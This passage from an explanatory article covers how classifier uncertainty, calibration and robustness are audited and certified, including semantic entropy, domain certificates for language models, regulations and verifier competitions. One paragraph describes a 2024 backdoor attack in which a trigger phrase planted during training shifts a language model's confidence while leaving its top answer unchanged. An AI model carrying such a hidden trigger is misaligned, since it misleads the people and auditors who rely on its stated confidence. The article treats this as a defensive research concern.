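The audit can detect artificial uncertainty only if it shows up in the reference cases. If the targeted group makes up 1% of the sample, a 40-point gap between accuracy and confidence in that group adds just 0.4 points to the average calibration error, so the auditor has to check each confidence level separately. Genuinely uncertain cases can also make the gap harder to detect. If the model is right on 90% of the targeted cases but gives them confidence near 0.5, and half the cases at that level are ones it really does get right only 50% of the time, overall accuracy there is 70% and the gap shrinks to about 20 points.

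In lending, an audit may lack labels for the people it is meant to protect, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The auditor would need repayment records from another lender, or a trial in which some rejected applicants get loans.

### Language models

The entropy of a language model used as a classifier can be computed in several ways. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so its token entropy can be as high as 10.8 nats. To classify a film review, an engineer can keep only the probabilities of the label tokens and rescale them to sum to 1. If "positive" has probability 0.30 and "negative" 0.10, the rescaled values are 0.75 and 0.25, with an entropy of 0.56 nats. Rescaling discards the 60% of the probability that went to other tokens, which may be a sign that the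 model is not performing the intended task.

For longer answers, token entropy mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that is equally likely to answer "Paris" or "It's Paris" has an entropy of 0.69 nats over its answers, although both name the same city. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect made-up answers, removes the uncertainty about wording. The system samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and computes the entropy over the groups. If six of ten answers mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the result is 0.90 nats. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, so the method doesn't detect the error.

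Attackers can manipulate these measures for language models, as they can for images. Zeng and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who tampers with a language model's training can plant a trigger phrase. When the phrase appears in a multiple-choice question, the model's probabilities move towards a pattern the attacker chose, but its top answer stays the same. Semantic entropy relies on a second model to decide which answers mean the same thing, and an attacker could target that model too.

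Certificates for language models are still very limited. Besides bounding attention entropy, Zhang and colleagues checked whether GPT-2's next token stays the same when each number representing the input changes by up to 0.002. They certified 40% of 50 samples with the larger of the two safety margins described earlier and 54% with the smaller. The result covers only one token of an answer that may contain hundreds.

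Emde and other colleagues took a different route in 2025, in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*. Their certificate limits the chance that a specialized assistant gives a particular off-topic answer. It uses a second, small model trained only on the permitted topic, which never sees the user's prompt. Write L(y|x) for the main model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and G(y) for the small model's probability of the same answer. The system draws an answer from the main model and accepts it only if

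L(y|x) ≤ R × G(y)

where R is a limit that can depend on the answer's length. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then refuses. The chance of drawing y in T attempts is at most T × L(y|x), so for every prompt

probability of answering y ≤ T × R × G(y)

If a tax assistant's small model gives a recipe for explosives a probability of 10⁻³⁰, with R = 10¹⁰ and T = 1, no prompt can make the system output that recipe with a probability above 10⁻²⁰.

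This guarantee needs no perturbation set, because its right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt. But it limits each answer separately, and there may be a huge number of ways to phrase the same recipe. It also doesn't establish whether the tax advice is correct or how uncertain the model is about it.

### What rules and standards ask for

Official texts require robustness in general terms. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article doesn't specify how large a change a system must withstand, require a proof, or mention entropy or calibration.

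In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (2023) recommends that organizations document how far a system's performance generalizes beyond the conditions in which they developed it. It also recommends including measures of uncertainty with test results, such as the margin of error in a measured accuracy. This is different from a model's uncertainty about one input.

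The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) comes closest to the subject, because it gives a method for choosing and applying formal proofs of robustness to neural networks. A company could use an entropy certificate as evidence under any of these texts, but it would have to justify its own choice of perturbation set and threshold.

### The case for certificates

Asking for certificates before deploying a classifier can reveal that small changes to its input fool it, even when its accuracy is high. The 2026 competition included three traffic-sign classifiers, the best of which was 96.45% accurate on German signs. The 45 problems set for them allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps per pixel. No program proved any of the 45, and αβ-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

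Proofs are also practical for small networks with well-defined inputs. The aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that predict how long a component will last, each with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Seven programs settled all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to 17. Many industrial classifiers that use sensor readings or tabular data are no larger, and their inputs often have known error limits that define a natural perturbation set.

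Verifiers are also getting easier to write. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, was written over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than αβ-CROWN, and gave no incorrect results. AI programming tools may also help attackers find inputs that today's tests miss, which makes guarantees that don't depend on the attack more valuable.

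Outsiders can check a certificate by running another verifier on the same network and perturbation set. A counterexample is easier to check, since anyone can feed it to the network. The competition's rules reflect this difference. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. Ladner and colleagues write that they eventually want programs to supply a proof whenever they report that a property is true, so that users would no longer have to trust the verifier.
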